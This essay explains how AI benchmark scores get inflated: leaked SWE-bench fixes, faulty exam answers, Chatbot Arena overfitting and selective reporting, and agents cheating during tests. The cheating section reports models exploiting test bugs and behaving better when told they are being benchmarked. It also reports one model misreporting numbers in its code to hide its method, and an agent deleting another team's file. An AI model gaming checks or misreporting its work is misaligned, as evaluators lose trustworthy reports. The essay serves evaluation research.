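The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

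Suppose two models would score 50% and 60% on a coding test without special preparation, and these scores rank them correctly by coding ability. If the weaker model's developer raises its score by 15 points by training it on practice questions, that model will lead by 65% to 60%, although it may still be worse at every other coding task.

AI benchmark scores can overstate a model's ability in at least four ways. Answers can leak into training data, and developers can train models on tasks that resemble the test. A company can also try many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Finally, a model can satisfy the person or program checking its work without doing the task.

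### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark METR used in its study of project maintainers, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a bug that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February. The original fixes for the benchmark's problems are public, so models can learn them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone, including the line numbers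 of the change.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore account for much of the recent progress, though OpenAI didn't show that it explained all 31 solutions.

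Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out. If those 82 problems are impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that has memorized the original fix can score higher because it can supply the arbitrary name the test requires, so near the top of the scale, scores depended more on memory than on skill.

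OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found some leaks there too, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

Humanity's Last Exam has errors for a different reason. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Experts who then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions for the exam's organisers disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

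The way the organisers selected questions probably contributed to this. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model is nearly always marked wrong on a question whose official answer is incorrect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have incorrect answers, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

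If 18% of the answers were wrong across the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, and Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% would be about 8 points below the maximum instead of about 26. Other subjects may have fewer errors, however. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. With fewer questions, the margin of chance error for a model that scores 65% grows from about two points to three, but removing bad questions is worth that small loss of precision.

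### Look-alike training and selective reporting

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests and found that developers could prepare for them even though there are no fixed answers to leak. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they also ran experiments to test their claims.

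In one experiment, researchers trained several versions of a model with the same training budget, varying only the share of data that came from the arena. As that share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment doesn't show that any particular company trained its models this way.

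Some companies had far more opportunity to do so. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than a third between them. Keeping test questions private wouldn't solve this, because developers can train on similar ones. ARC Prize suspects that developers did this with its grid puzzles.

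The arena also let some companies test models privately and choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Testing several versions is normal in development, but publishing only the highest rating makes a model look better than it is, because the highest rating is usually partly due to luck.

To measure the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

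The margin of error for the identical copies was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. If a company entered 27 identical copies, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, whereas a single entry's rating would be too high about as often as too low. Twenty points is a modest difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places.

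### Satisfying the checker without doing the task

Agents can also exploit faults in a test while taking it. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. Its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR treated the model's cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
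|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This is sensible for judging how much work a model will do properly, since cheating leaves the task undone. However, it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the problem honestly if no shortcut had been available. Excluding the cheating attempts also has a drawback, since it leaves METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model it was testing was not far ahead of its rivals.

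These estimates also depend on detecting runs in which the model cheated. METR needs about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Reading a model's reasoning can help reveal cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases. But METR worries that future models might learn to hide such behaviour. It credits OpenAI for not training models to change what they write in their reasoning, since that could teach them to conceal their intentions.

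Cheating rates differ greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. A test that checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

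A low rate may not carry over to ordinary work, though, if a model detects tests and behaves better in them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

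This was a quick, tentative experiment with one task, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 cheats in general. Cheating can also be hard to spot. On a wider set of tasks, peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, but then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, which hid what its solutions were doing.

### The cost of staying ahead

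When a program can check the answers, a test is easy to run, but developers can also easily train models on similar tasks. Benchmarks that rely on human judgment should be harder to train for, though they also cost more.

The table compares some of these costs, using the earlier figures for Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index, and assuming that each of the index's three graders spends 11 minutes on a project.

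| Work needed | Approximate cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Write one expert exam question | $200 | Once per question |
| Have ten people play one ARC-AGI-3 game | $130 to $180 | Once per game |
| Have one specialist attempt a 40-hour task | $8,000 to $14,000 | At least once per task |
| Grade 240 freelance projects | 132 hours of graders' time | Once for every model |

Exam questions are cheap to replace, and a designer can use each one to test every model. But the $200 covers only the prize money for contributors, not the cost of checking the answers, which Humanity's Last Exam didn't do well enough. Thorough checking takes a lot of labour. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and many faults still got through.

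Human grading takes less work to set up but has to be repeated for each model. GDPval's graders need over an hour for each comparison, so judging one model on the 220 public tasks takes more than 220 hours. Goodhart's law also applies to human grading. A model can learn to produce work that looks impressive, and a grader may miss a subtle mistake in a long, well-presented financial report.

Timing people on very long tasks is the most expensive item in the table. METR's November update had formal human baselines for only three of its long tasks, and specialists who can do such work cost $200 to $350 an hour. Each usable time costs more than the table shows, because only successful attempts produce one. In METR's original study, about 62% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each usable time for a 40-hour task would cost about $13,000 to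 $23,000. The success rate would probably be lower on harder tasks.

METR can save money by estimating task lengths instead of measuring them. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect individual horizons, so someone who only wants to follow the trend could accept rougher estimates and spend the money on a wider range of tasks. A claim that a model can do a 200-hour project needs better evidence about how long people take.

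### Private tasks, renewal and outside evaluators

Keeping tasks private is the simplest protection against leaks. Gray Swan does this with its tests, and OpenAI favours privately written tasks and human grading, as in GDPval, though it admits these take a lot of resources. Whoever runs a model can still record the questions a tester sends to it, so for open-source models METR looks for a hosting company that will not retain any data.

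When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for errors. FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. A designer could publish old tasks after replacing them, which would let others check past results without revealing the current test. But publishing tasks makes scores harder to interpret. Leaving out METR's public tasks greatly shortened one model's time horizon, even though METR found no sign of memorisation.

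Renewing a test suite regularly helps with both leaks and saturation, but it can make old and new scores hard to compare. When METR (2026) introduced its new suite in January, it did not retest the models from before 2023. It combined their old estimates with the new ones and got a long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same as with the old suite, although recent progress looked faster on the new one. The new suite was nearly saturated within months, so suites have to be renewed often to keep up with the best models.

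Outside evaluators are most useful against selective reporting, provided they publish every result. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit how many private versions each can test at once, for example to three. If a company tested 27 versions and all the ratings were public, visitors would know that the highest rating was partly luck.

METR is in a weaker position than a fully independent examiner. It publishes estimates it trusts once a model is public, but it lacks the staff to test every model and depends on developers for access. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its study of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. It also listed which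 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers could see that evidence was missing, though they couldn't judge it.

Fresh tasks from real work protect best against leaks, because the answers don't exist until somebody does the work. Epoch AI's tests on its staff's own tasks come close to this. But new tasks may be easier or harder than old ones, so a tester needs to give several models the same tasks at the same time and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

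Earning money from real customers has a similar advantage, but it still has a version of the checker problem, because a model can increase its balance by deceiving people.

### Training on paid work

If a developer trains a model on thousands of accounting tasks and it becomes a good accountant, employers should be satisfied, because the training has improved the work the benchmark was meant to measure. But a model can also score well by memorising the benchmark's answers, which are useless to a client with different accounts, or by learning to please graders with attractive slides while making just as many mistakes.

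Training on real work can still make a benchmark misleading about everything outside it. GDPval covers 44 occupations. Suppose an economy has 440 equally important ones, and a model does 40% of the tasks in each to a professional standard. Its developer then trains it on the 44 in the benchmark, which raises its success rate to 80% in those occupations and to 45% in the others. The benchmark score has doubled, but the average across all occupations is only

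0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 45% = 48.5%.

The improvement in the 44 occupations is real, but the sample no longer represents other occupations. A tester could detect this by secretly keeping some occupations out of the published benchmark and testing the model on them. If the model improved just as much in those, the training would have produced a broad skill. The published score would apply only to the occupations the developer had chosen to work on if the model hardly improved in the others.

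The problem would shrink as developers trained models on more kinds of work. A model that had learned every occupation this way could meet OpenAI's charter definition, but ARC Prize would still want to see how quickly it learned a new job.
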